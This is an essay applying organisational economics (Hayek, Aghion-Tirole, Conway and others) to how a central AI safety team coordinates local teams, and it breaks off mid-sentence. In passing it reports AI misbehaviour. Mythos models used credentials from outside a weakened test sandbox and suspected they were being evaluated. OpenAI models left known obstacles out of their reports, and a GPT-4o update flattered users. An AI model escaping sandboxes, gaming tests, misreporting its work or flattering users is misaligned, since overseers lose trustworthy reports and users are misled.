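# How a central AI safety team coordinates work it cannot know in detail

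## What a central safety team cannot know

An AI company divides the work of making a model among many teams. Some gather training data or write the exercises the model practises on. Others test the model, build products on it, run the computers or supervise hired workers. A central safety team, whatever a company calls it, is responsible for the safety of the company's systems as a whole. Each part of the work that one team owns is a component, and the team that builds or runs a component, and knows it best, is the local team. The central team has to judge system-level safety, meaning the safety of the components working together, but other people have most of the knowledge it needs. Economists and researchers who study organisations have worked on the same difficulty since at least the 1940s, and their answers partly apply here.

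Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 shows the difficulty in practice. Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everybody, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Whether the release is safe therefore depends on the model, the safeguards, the vetting of applicants and the products through which people reach it. The table uses invented but ordinary examples to sketch who would know what in a release of this kind.

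| Group | What reaches the central safety team | What stays with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | The broad sources of the training data | One supplier changed its file format in June, and a filter has skipped its files since |
| Authors of training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) | The list of environments and the model's scores | Two of the scorers accept a shortcut that only looks like a solution |
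| Evaluators | The share of test scenarios with a bad outcome | Some scenarios were contrived, and a few transcripts left the reader uneasy |
| Infrastructure engineers | An assurance that the test machines have no internet access | Somebody opened an exception for a software update and never closed it |
| Product team | The number of requests that the safeguards block | Users have learned to rephrase a blocked request in a particular way |
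| Contractors | Labelled examples and a rate of agreement | The instructions were unclear on one kind of case, so the workers settled on a convention of their own |

A central safety team sees more than the public does, but published documents give a fair idea of the form in which facts reach it. One example is the system card, the safety document that a company publishes with a model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) summarizes the training data as public information, material from third-party partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. That is presumably accurate, but it doesn't help with questions about a particular batch of data. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), most of the headings name tests or things tested, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucinations and a broken search tool. A fact seems to enter a system card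 mainly when somebody has already built a test that produces it.

Even a good test's results leave out much of what the people who ran it know. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escape, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment that should keep the model away from other systems). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement is probably real, but both new models also expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that behaved well only because it recognised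 the test could also score 3.1%. The people who wrote the scenarios and read the transcripts are best placed to judge whether that happened.

Interpreting a test result can also require knowledge from a different team. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which participants worked on research tasks with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would be impossible within 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 thought so. The teams also reported serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to particular product surfaces and tools. If a tool hindered participants, the trial may understate what the model can do, and the tool's maintainers are the people who could say by how much.

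Sometimes a local fact, such as what happened in particular evaluation runs, does reach the central team and change its judgement. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

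### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the economic problem a society faces is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. He was describing dispersed knowledge, the incomplete and often contradictory pieces of information that separate people hold about preferences and available means. If one mind had all the relevant information, he wrote, the only problem left would be the logical one of arranging things so that the rate at which one good can replace another is the same in all their uses.

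Hayek argued that everybody plans, and that the dispute is over who should do it. A central authority works better than separate planners if it is easier to bring the scattered knowledge to one place than to give each planner the extra information they need to fit their plans together. Which is easier depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek granted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He contrasted this with knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place, such as that of a shipper who earns a living from the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers, or of somebody in a factory who knows that a certain machine is standing idle.

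A central safety team resembles Hayek's body of experts. It may well know more than any product team about how models deceive their testers or how safeguards fail in general. But the open exception on the test machines is a local fact, the kind Hayek called knowledge of time and place.

Hayek also argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change. If a plan could hold for years, a centre might eventually gather the knowledge it needed. A central safety team faces such changes too. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor ten weeks later, so an inventory of local facts compiled for one would have been partly out of date for the other. The relevant circumstances also change during a single model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out sandboxes for the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection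 against misuse for external use.

His other point is that compiling statistics for a centre means lumping together things that differ in place, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences. A modern example comes from Help Net Security, which reports that in early testing across three products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The drop could come from fewer mistaken blocks or from more harmful requests getting through. Anthropic states that the safeguards are as robust as before, but nobody can confirm that from the count alone.

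In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had given a lot of weight to immediate ratings, such as the thumbs-up, and that the model had drifted into insincere support. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking a medicine, and a thumbs-up in that conversation would have counted the same as one for a recipe.

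### What it costs to move knowledge, and what will not move

Hayek took the distribution of knowledge as given and did not ask how hard it would be to change. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) centres its theory on that difficulty. It places knowledge on a scale from general, which is easy to transfer between people, to specific, which is hard to transfer. Knowledge is transferred only when the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not transfer physics to the buyer.

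People acquire much specific knowledge as a by-product of work they would do anyway. Passing it on takes far more effort, which people tend to overlook after an accident. The missing fact often fits in one sentence, so everybody asks why the engineer did not send it. But the engineer would have had to know in advance that it would matter. Otherwise, the only way to be sure of sending it was to send every other oddity of the system too, most of which nobody would ever need. Jensen and Meckling argue that the relevant cost is the expected cost of transferring that whole body of knowledge.

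They also disagree with Hayek about scientific knowledge. It applies widely, but they count it as specific too because it is hard to absorb. Specific knowledge therefore exists at every level of a company, and the central safety team also has knowledge that is hard to pass on. A product team will not gain a safety researcher's understanding from a memo. Better communication could move decisions toward the center or away from it, depending on whose knowledge becomes easier to send. The same is true of AI tools that read every log and transcript.

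Some knowledge resists transfer more stubbornly. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began from the observation that people know things which they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. There is a rule, which Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, quotes from Polanyi: for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed,

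$$\kappa \propto \frac{1}{v^2},$$

so that at twice the speed a quarter of the curvature will do. Nobody learns to ride from this formula. In Polanyi's terms the rider attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small movements for it, and if she turned her full attention to the movements she would ride worse.

He thought recognition works similarly. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease and still be unable to recognise it until he has practised at the bedside. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking. In the same way, an experienced evaluator may sense that a model is tailoring its behaviour to the test before she can point to any evidence in the transcript.

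Scholars disagree about how much of this can ever become a written rule. Management writers often treat tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has made explicit yet. Tsoukas argues that this misreads Polanyi, because the skill lies in integrating the particulars, and a list of particulars leaves the integration out. Polanyi accepted that study can identify some elements of a skill and that this can help in training. Preston (2022) denies that Polanyi's many cases share one pattern. A cautious safety team would take each case separately. It could probably write down some of what the uneasy evaluator noticed, and a checklist made from it would catch some transcripts, but the team shouldn't assume that the checklist could replace her.

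### Where the comparison with an economy fails

Hayek thought that people on the spot know their own surroundings but too little about everyone else's to decide alone. His remedy was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users use less. Most of them move in the right direction without being ordered to and without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new use for tin has appeared.

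A company uses authority instead of such prices. Jensen and Meckling explain the difference through the right to sell. In a market, the owner of a decision right (the recognised power to settle a given question) can usually sell it and keep the proceeds. People who know how to use an asset well tend to buy the rights over it, and they gain or lose by what they then decide. Inside a company, an engineer who sees a hole in a classifier (a program that screens requests for danger) cannot buy the classifier from the team that runs it. Managers have to assign decision rights deliberately and give people some other reason to use them well.

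Risk widens the gap. If one team gives a model access to email, a loosely written scorer in another team's training environment may become more dangerous, but the scorer's author sees no price increase that would signal the change. Jensen and Meckling acknowledge that markets themselves work badly when people do not bear the full cost of their actions, as with pollution, and a risk that one team creates for the whole company is a problem of this type. A company could invent an internal charge for risk, but whoever set it would need much of the knowledge whose absence caused the problem.

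Safety work differs from Hayek's case in two other ways. Hayek was content if most people adjusted roughly correctly, since small errors in the use of tin do little harm, but in safety the failure of a single component can make the whole system fail. He also assumed that somebody holds each piece of the knowledge, whereas a hazard that arises only when two components interact may be unknown to both teams. Authority has advantages over prices here, because a manager can order the two teams to meet and can stop the work of both.

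### Three reasons why the centre does not know

A central safety team may not know something that someone else knows, for any of three reasons. The knowledge may be tacit, so that its holder could not put it into words even if asked. It may be impractical to pass on even though the holder could explain it, because the explanation would take more time than anybody can spare or because nobody can tell beforehand which of a thousand such facts will matter. Or the holder may have a reason to withhold it.

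Hayek says little in his essay about withheld knowledge. Jensen and Meckling treat it as unavoidable, because the people to whom a company delegates decisions have their own aims. They call the expense of controlling this, together with the loss that remains, agency costs. The motive need not be bad. A team may have promised a launch date, and the engineer who reports the open exception may have to admit that he opened it. Something similar can happen when AI agents do the local work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Whether or not the models have anything like a motive, the reader of the report still lacks those facts.

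When an evaluator leaves the "concerns" field of a form empty, the central team cannot tell why from the form. She may have felt uneasy without being able to explain it, she may have had forty strange transcripts and only an hour to write them up, or her manager may have needed a clean result by Friday. If she was short of time, a shorter form would help, as would one that asks only about departures from the expected (management by exception). Neither would help with unease she cannot explain, which requires somebody to sit with her and read the transcripts, or the team to leave the decision to her. If the problem was her manager's deadline, the company needs to protect people who speak up and get a second look from somebody who does not depend on the launch.

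A company that cannot remove these gaps can still coordinate around them, and it has eight means of doing so:

- It can divide decision rights, such as the right to release a model, between the centre and the local teams.
- It can fix interfaces, which settle what one component may assume about another and must provide to it, and leave everything else to the teams.
- It can set standards, central requirements that many components must meet, including those in its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.
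- It can open channels for reporting and for escalation, which means passing a problem upward when the person who found it cannot or may not settle it.
- It can make named people answer for the whole, to counter diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to act less on a problem because others could act.
- It can choose where the safety team sits and whom it reports to, and can place embedded safety staff, specialists who work inside a local team.
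- It can check what the centre hears, by audit, by demanding a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) or by admitting an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access to internal systems.
- It can give somebody the power to stop work when something goes wrong.

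## Who should decide, the centre or the local team

For each kind of decision, a company has to settle whether the central safety team or a local team has the last word. The local team knows more, but it may want something slightly different from what is best for the company, even if only because it has promised a launch date. The central team cares about the whole company but may not know enough to decide well. Economists have studied this choice with mathematical models. These are far simpler than an AI company, and they help mainly by showing which facts the answer depends on.

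### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project from several, and for each of them at least one project would be very bad. Each may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she takes the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she doesn't, she can still overrule him, but she would be choosing blindly and might choose a much worse project. She therefore approves his proposal as long as their aims are not too far apart, which gives him real authority even though she has formal authority.

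An uninformed safety sign-off works in the same way. Take some invented figures. A local team understands 90 of every 100 releases well enough to judge them, the centre understands 10, and there is no connection between the ones each understands. When both understand a release, they prefer the same option 60% of the time. The centre's formal right changes the outcome only if both understand the release and they disagree, and the share of releases where that happens is

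$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (1-0.6) = 0.036,$$

or fewer than four in 100. In 81 of the 100, the centre signs a proposal that it cannot judge. Its signature looks the same on all of them.

This gets worse when a superior has many subordinates, and so less attention for each, or is in a hurry, and so stops looking sooner. In Aghion and Tirole's treatment of urgency, a product earns money only until a better one replaces it, so each week of investigation uses up a larger share of the product's life when that life is short. They also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate may gain by submitting a proposal late if the superior would dislike it. A safety team could reasonably treat a last-minute request for sign-off as a reason to look harder.

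The centre could respond by investigating more, but this discourages local staff from investigating themselves. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him gains less from being well informed, so he puts less effort into finding out. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where everybody knows beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. By that reasoning, a company can check as often as it likes whether anybody has connected the test machines to the internet. But an evaluator whose job is to find hazards that nobody has listed may search less hard if the centre habitually replaces her judgement with its own.

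Formal authority can also reduce the information the centre receives. If their aims differ enough, a subordinate withholds information that would help his superior investigate his proposal, because she might use it to reject the proposal. He has no such reason if the final decision is his. Even when reports are honest, the right to decide may not give the centre control. In Deimen and Szalay's model, one division truthfully reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the other takes the advice at face value, so the informed division gets its way whoever has the right to decide. A central team that receives an evaluator's summary without the transcripts is in much the same position as the uninformed division.

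### Delegating, or deciding on reports

The centre loses less by keeping a decision when reports are a good substitute for local knowledge. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) analyses a simple case that goes back to Crawford and Sobel (1982). The paper is about an investor whose financial adviser earns commission, but the same mathematics applies to a decision about a release.

In a simple model, a release can lie anywhere from 0 (tightly restricted) to 1 (fully open). One point on this scale is right for the company, and beforehand every point is equally likely to be the right one. The local team knows which point it is, and the centre doesn't. The team wants a release that is more open than the right one by a fixed amount *b*, and the centre knows this. The loss is the square of the distance from the right point, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad.

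If the centre delegates, the team uses everything it knows and goes too far by *b* every time. The cost to the company is

$$b^2.$$

If the centre keeps the decision and asks the team for a report, it cannot get an exact one. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the right point is 0.5, so the team wants 0.6. If the centre believed exact figures, the team would report 0.6. If the centre subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the team would soon report 0.7. Only vague reports can be reliable, because a team that can choose only between "restricted" and "wide" can't exaggerate by a little. In this example, the dividing line between the two is 0.3. The centre chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "restricted" and 0.65 for "wide". When the right point is exactly 0.3, the team wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. Below 0.3, the team prefers 0.15, so it has no reason to lie.

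Each range is 4*b* longer than the one before it. "Restricted" covers three tenths of the scale and "wide" covers the other seven tenths. The centre therefore learns more from a report that goes against the team's own lean, and it should take a product team's request for tighter limits on its own launch fairly literally.

Let *N* be the greatest number of different reports that can survive in this way. It is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1, and the cost of deciding on reports is

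$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The table compares this with delegation and with delegation under a cap, where the centre forbids anything above 1 − *b* and lets the team choose freely below that.

| Team's lean, *b* | Usable reports, *N* | Cost of delegating | Cost of deciding on reports | Cost of delegating under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
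| 0.27 | 1 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

With a lean of 0.1, the loss from deciding on reports is about three times the loss from delegation. In a release decision, the company loses less by letting the product team open the model a little too widely than by relying on a report that can only be "restricted" or "wide". Delegation's advantage grows as the two sides' interests get closer, and at a lean of 0.01 the loss from reports is about 33 times the loss from delegation.

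With a lean of 0.3, the centre does better by deciding itself, even though it learns nothing from the team. The team makes the same report in every case, so the centre always picks 0.5, which does less harm than letting a team with that much lean decide. In the row for 0.27, reports are also worthless, but delegating still does less harm. Both are true for any lean between 0.25 and about 0.289.

Dessein generalised the comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) and found that a superior does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. So the more a safety team already knows about a decision, the smaller the conflict of interest it should accept when delegating. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for safety teams that require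 sign-off, because a sign-off is a veto. The likely reason is that a team that expects a veto shapes its proposal to get past it, so the proposal reveals less of what the team knows. Dessein found that in some cases the superior does best to hand the decision to an intermediary, and a safety specialist inside a product group might fill that role.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) lists cases where these results can fail. Reports can work better than delegation if the centre has private knowledge of its own, if the local team sees only one aspect of the situation, or if the centre is unsure how far and in which direction the team leans. All of these are common in an AI company. The central team has general expertise, for example, and the team that maintains a classifier may never have seen the training environments.

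Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also tested in a laboratory whether managers would keep a decision or delegate it. A worker knew which of four situations had arisen, and a manager did not. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's favourite paid her 120 and the worker 10, the worker's favourite paid her 10 and the worker 120, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The manager could decide after receiving a message from the worker, or could delegate and rule out some of the projects. Managers often kept the decision, but whether they did so was not clearly related to how likely conflict was. Those who delegated ruled out more projects when conflict was more likely. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they clashed, so their reports were more informative than the simpler predictions allow. This is only limited reassurance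 for a safety team, because it most needs to hear about the cases where interests conflict.

Some managers may also keep decisions for themselves because they like making them, and this could happen in a central safety team too. Dessein and Holden (2021) model organisations in which people value power for itself, and find that those at the top hoard decision rights the most.

### How far the calculation fits safety

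The squared loss treats a release that is too open and one that is too restricted as equally bad. In safety the first is often far worse. Suppose that going too far costs 25 times as much as holding back by the same distance, and that the team's lean is still 0.1. Delegation now costs 25 × 0.01, or 0.25. A centre that hears nothing at all and always chooses the point *a* expects to lose

$$\frac{25a^3}{3}+\frac{(1-a)^3}{3},$$

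which is smallest at *a* = 1/6, where it comes to about 0.23. So a lean that made delegation the clear winner under equal losses is now just large enough for an ignorant centre to win. It wins by being extremely cautious, and five sixths of its loss comes from releases that it restricts more than necessary.

A cap does better here too. If the centre forbids everything above one half and leaves the rest to the team, the loss falls to 0.15. The team can still use its knowledge when a restricted release is right, but it can no longer make the largest mistakes. Placing the cap is hard because the centre has to know roughly how biased the team is and how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. It also has to keep to the cap when a persuasive team asks for an exception.

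Dessein's 2000 working paper includes the superior's risk aversion among the factors that change the benefits of delegation. Aghion and Tirole mention that a company may rule out full delegation because the subordinate could, in some circumstances, impose very bad decisions. When the possible losses are lopsided, even a fairly small bias in the local team can be enough reason not to delegate fully.

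Harm to outsiders also changes the comparison, because *b*² measures only what the company loses. If losses are again equal and the lean is 0.1, but the centre itself prefers releases 0.15 wider than would be right for the public, the company still loses less by delegating (0.010 against 0.031). The public loses about 0.063 under delegation, which is (0.1 + 0.15)², and about 0.053 if the centre decides, which is 0.031 + 0.15². The company would therefore delegate even though the public would be better off if the centre decided. Neither arrangement removes the centre's own 0.15 lean, which needs pressure from outside the company.

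Aghion and Tirole observe that companies tend to centralise decisions that affect other divisions or the whole firm, such as advertising and bargaining with unions, and to delegate manufacturing and purchasing. Companies consider harm to third parties in these decisions mainly because of reputation and the law. Aghion and Tirole also report a growing view among legal specialists that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, since they then have more real control. This is reasonable, but the added liability could give a company less reason to relieve an overloaded centre.

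The assumption that nobody can check a report probably overstates the case for delegation more than any other. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the recipient can verify it without effort or expense, and soft if it is only a suggestion. Everything the team says in Ottaviani's example is soft. Hard information gives formal authority some force even when the person who holds it is uninformed. In a variation on their model, one of the projects would harm the superior and she cannot tell which. She can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A central safety team can likewise withhold approval of a release until it sees evidence that rules out a particular harm. It need not understand the whole system, but it must specify that harm beforehand and be able to interpret the evidence. An evaluator's unease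 about a transcript stays soft however the centre asks for it, so the comparison between delegation and unverifiable reports still applies to that part of her knowledge.

### Decisions that have to fit together

The discussion so far has considered only one local team, but a company has many, and their decisions need to fit together. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that this need alone does not justify central control, although it is a common argument for it.

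They consider two divisions. Each has a decision to make, *d*₁ or *d*₂, and local conditions, *θ*₁ or *θ*₂, that only its own manager knows. The first division's profit is

$$\pi_1 = K_1-(d_1-\theta_1)^2-\delta(d_1-d_2)^2,$$

and the second division's profit has the same form. *K*₁ is the most that the division could earn. A decision that ignores local conditions costs money, and so does one that fails to match the other division's decision, with *δ* measuring how much the match matters. Each manager cares about both divisions but puts at least half the weight on his own. Either a headquarters that cares equally about both makes the two decisions after hearing from the managers, or the managers talk to each other and each makes his own.

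Managers always tell headquarters at least as much as they tell each other, but the difference narrows as the need for coordination grows. When coordination matters a great deal, headquarters enforces a compromise and pays little attention to what either manager says about local conditions. Each manager foresees this and exaggerates, so headquarters learns less. When managers decide for themselves, a greater need for coordination gives them more reason to listen to each other and less reason to exaggerate, because a mismatch would hurt both and each needs to know what the other will do.

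In the formulas of Alonso and colleagues, if each manager puts 75% of the weight on his own division, raising *δ* from 1 to 10 increases the share of the uncertainty that remains after a report to headquarters from about 7% to nearly 10%. It reduces the share that remains after the managers talk to each other from about 12% to 10%.

"When Does Coordination Require Centralization?" proves that if managers give their own division's profits more than half the weight but less than 17/28, about 61%, it is better to let them decide separately, however much coordination matters. Separate decisions are also better at any weight if coordination matters little enough. Central decisions are better only when coordination matters and managers strongly favour their own divisions. A company may therefore be choosing between centralising decisions and getting teams to care about each other's results. General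 Motors tried something like the second in 1923, when its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a technical committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas while the division managers kept their authority.

This result may not hold in an AI company. A team whose managers judge it by its own launch probably puts far more than 61% of the weight on its own results, which would again be a reason to have a centre decide. The two managers also know that their decisions interact, but the team that grants email access and the person who wrote the loose scorer may not. The centre can notice such a connection and bring the teams together without taking the decision from either.

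### Whether AI changes the answer

All of this assumes that local teams know things the centre doesn't. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces this assumption to Hayek and argues that sufficiently powerful AI would weaken it in two ways. AI can learn from records, transcripts and the traces of expert work, and so turn local and tacit knowledge into a form that can be passed on. It can also let a headquarters take in and reason about far more information than any group of people could.

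They build this into a model of who should own a firm's assets. As long as only the local manager can hold the local knowledge, the firm does better if he also owns the asset that the knowledge is about, because he then has a stronger reason to invest in learning. Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own both. Suppose there are *n* identical local managers and headquarters can keep track of *K* of their operations. Let *λ* be the factor by which joint direction raises the value of what a manager puts in, and *α* the share of that value he could realise alone. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

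$$\lambda > \frac{n}{K}\left(1+\frac{n+1}{n-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With 20 managers and *α* at 0.2, if headquarters can follow only five operations, joint direction must multiply value almost fivefold to guarantee that central ownership is better. If headquarters can follow all 20, a gain of about 22% is enough for that guarantee. Central ownership might still be better with smaller gains, but the result doesn't guarantee it.

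Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes largely from shops. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system at headquarters that told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers began choosing what each store stocked. These cases show that information technology can move decisions to the centre. But a shop repeats the same decisions every day and learns by evening whether they were right, while a safety team deciding about an unfamiliar hazard has no such repetition or quick feedback.

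Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge part of this. Machine learning does worst in the long tail, the many rare situations with little data, and they note that in medicine safety-critical errors matter most in these cases. Communication delays, periods of turbulence and laws that require human oversight can also keep decisions local. They expect the human advantage on rare cases to shrink as AI improves, which seems plausible, but nobody knows how quickly this will happen for hazards that AI itself creates.

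Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, which names Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, rejects the premise. It argues that somebody has already decided what to record before any system learns from the data, and that the record omits the tacit judgement behind that decision. The same problem applies to safety logs. If nobody thought to log which test scenarios the evaluators found contrived, even a very capable reader can't recover that information from the logs. The problem is smaller if AI tools can request new measurements, but someone or something still has to suspect that a measurement is worth taking.

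The same essay adds that some knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and the company learned otherwise only by selling the Walkman. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues similarly that AI can collect information but that contextual knowledge arises only through purposeful action. He applies this to firms as well as states and concludes that AI may increase the amount of planning without improving it.

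Both are defending markets and prices, which a safety team does not have. Davidson's claim that AI cannot acquire such knowledge also looks too strong now that AI agents run tests and carry out their own projects. Their point about timing is harder to answer. Before a product is in use, no database contains facts about how its users will rephrase a blocked request. Whoever acts first, whether an engineer or an agent, learns this first. What an agent learns must also still reach the centre, and OpenAI found that its models sometimes leave known obstacles out of their reports, which suggests that this step can fail.

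If it becomes easier for a central team to investigate, local teams could also put less effort into learning. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who can become informed more easily overrules her subordinates more often, and they put less effort into learning as a result. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation may weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. A central team with an AI system that reads every log would catch some problems that it now misses. But if it also used the system to overrule evaluators routinely, they would have less reason to look for problems that never appear in a log.

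## Interfaces that let details stay with the local team

A company can reduce how much the centre or a local team must learn to decide well by defining a fixed interface between two components. Suppose the author of a training environment can assume that the test machines have no internet access. She doesn't need to know how the infrastructure engineers block it, and they can change their method without telling her as long as the machines still can't reach the internet. This saves effort on both sides, but it works only if the assumption is true and covers everything that matters to her.

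### How an interface saves knowledge

Simon (1962) observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* that many complex systems allow this kind of separation, and called them nearly decomposable. Parts within a group affect each other strongly and quickly, while the groups affect each other weakly and slowly. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those within one room even out in hours, but the rooms take days to do the same. One can predict a cubicle's temperature over an afternoon while ignoring the other rooms. Over a week the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

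Interfaces between teams reduce the number of pairs of people who must follow each other's work. If forty people all had to follow each other's work, there would be 780 such pairs. If the work splits cleanly into five teams of eight, there are only 140, all within teams. There are also ten pairs of teams, each of which needs only an interface.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) addresses where to split work by comparing two ways of dividing one small program. The program takes a list of titles, rotates each title to make a version starting with each of its words, and sorts the results alphabetically. The obvious division follows the order of the work, with separate modules for input, shifting, sorting and output. All of these modules depend on how the computer stores the lines, so a programmer who changes the storage format has to change every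 module. Parnas's alternative gives storage a module of its own. The other modules call it to get a character by line, word and position, so only its programmer has to know the format.

This is information hiding. Parnas advised designers to start by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and then to hide each one from the rest of the program in its own module. Separate groups could then work with little need to talk to each other. He also warned that, with the usual programming methods, a program divided this way would in most cases run less efficiently.

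A data team could hide a supplier's file format in the same way, by promising the other teams that its filter has screened every document. But in the earlier example, the supplier changed its format in June and the filter began to skip files. The promise became false, and the other teams could not see that anything had changed. They can safely ignore the format only while somebody on the data team checks that the promise still holds.

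Someone also has to define the interfaces before the teams start work. *Design Rules* (Baldwin and Clark, 2000) describes a design as having a small set of visible rules that every team must follow and a much larger hidden part that each team decides alone. The visible rules specify which modules exist, how they connect and how to test whether a module conforms. The book's main case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. A central office at IBM set and enforced the rules, and dozens of teams around the world controlled whatever did not affect other modules.

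They also calculate what such a division is worth. Suppose a redesign changes a product's value by a random amount, equally likely to be good or bad, that follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The company keeps the redesign only if it is an improvement, so the expected gain is about 0.4*σ*. If the product consists of *j* equal and independent modules, the standard deviation for each is *σ*/√*j*, and the company can keep or reject each module's redesign separately. The expected gain is then

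$$j \times 0.4\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{j}} = 0.4\,\sigma\sqrt{j}.$$

With 16 modules it is four times as large, because the company can keep a good redesign of one module while rejecting a bad redesign of another.

The calculation assumes that the modules' values add up, which may be roughly right for speed or cost but is wrong for many hazards. If each of 16 independent modules has a 1% chance of a fault, and any one fault is enough to cause harm, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Baldwin and Clark caution that whoever writes the rules must already know a great deal about the inside of the modules, and that a poor division tends to show up only when the teams put the modules together. So the centre must still learn enough at the start to tell each team what that team can safely ignore.

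### Systems that copy their makers

The boundaries between components often follow the organisation chart. Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure. Two groups have to talk to agree on an interface, so interfaces appear where people already talk. In one of his examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine) and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second ran in three.

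For safety, the more worrying part of Conway's argument concerns designs that never appear. *How do committees invent?* (Chidera, 2022) quotes him as writing that any team structure rules out some designs "because the necessary communication paths do not exist". If the data team and the product team never meet, nobody may think of a safeguard that needs both.

Conway offered little evidence for his thesis, and the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because, as he recalled, the editors thought he hadn't proved it. Later research gave the thesis more support. According to Softpanorama, a website that reprints the paper, a team at Harvard Business School found that distributed teams tend to build more modular products. Three other studies looked at what happens when communication and design do not match.

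*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) studied the design of a large aircraft engine at Pratt & Whitney. Engineers identified which of the engine's 54 components depended on which others, for example because heat or force passed between them. The teams that designed the components reported which other teams they had dealt with on technical matters. There were 2,862 possible links, counting each direction separately.

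| | Teams dealt with each other | Teams did not |
|---|---|---|
| One component depended on the other | 349 | 220 |
| No dependence identified | 74 | 2,219 |

In 39% of the cases where one component depended on another, the teams reported no direct technical contact. These gaps were more common when the two teams belonged to different groups. Some were probably harmless, since two teams can exchange information through a third, and a settled interface is supposed to make conversation unnecessary. The study counted missing contacts but did not trace what problems they caused.

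Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley (2008), in *Socio-Technical Congruence*, did connect coordination with performance. They used the records of a data-storage company where 114 developers worked in eight teams at three sites. To find out who needed to coordinate, they multiplied matrices:

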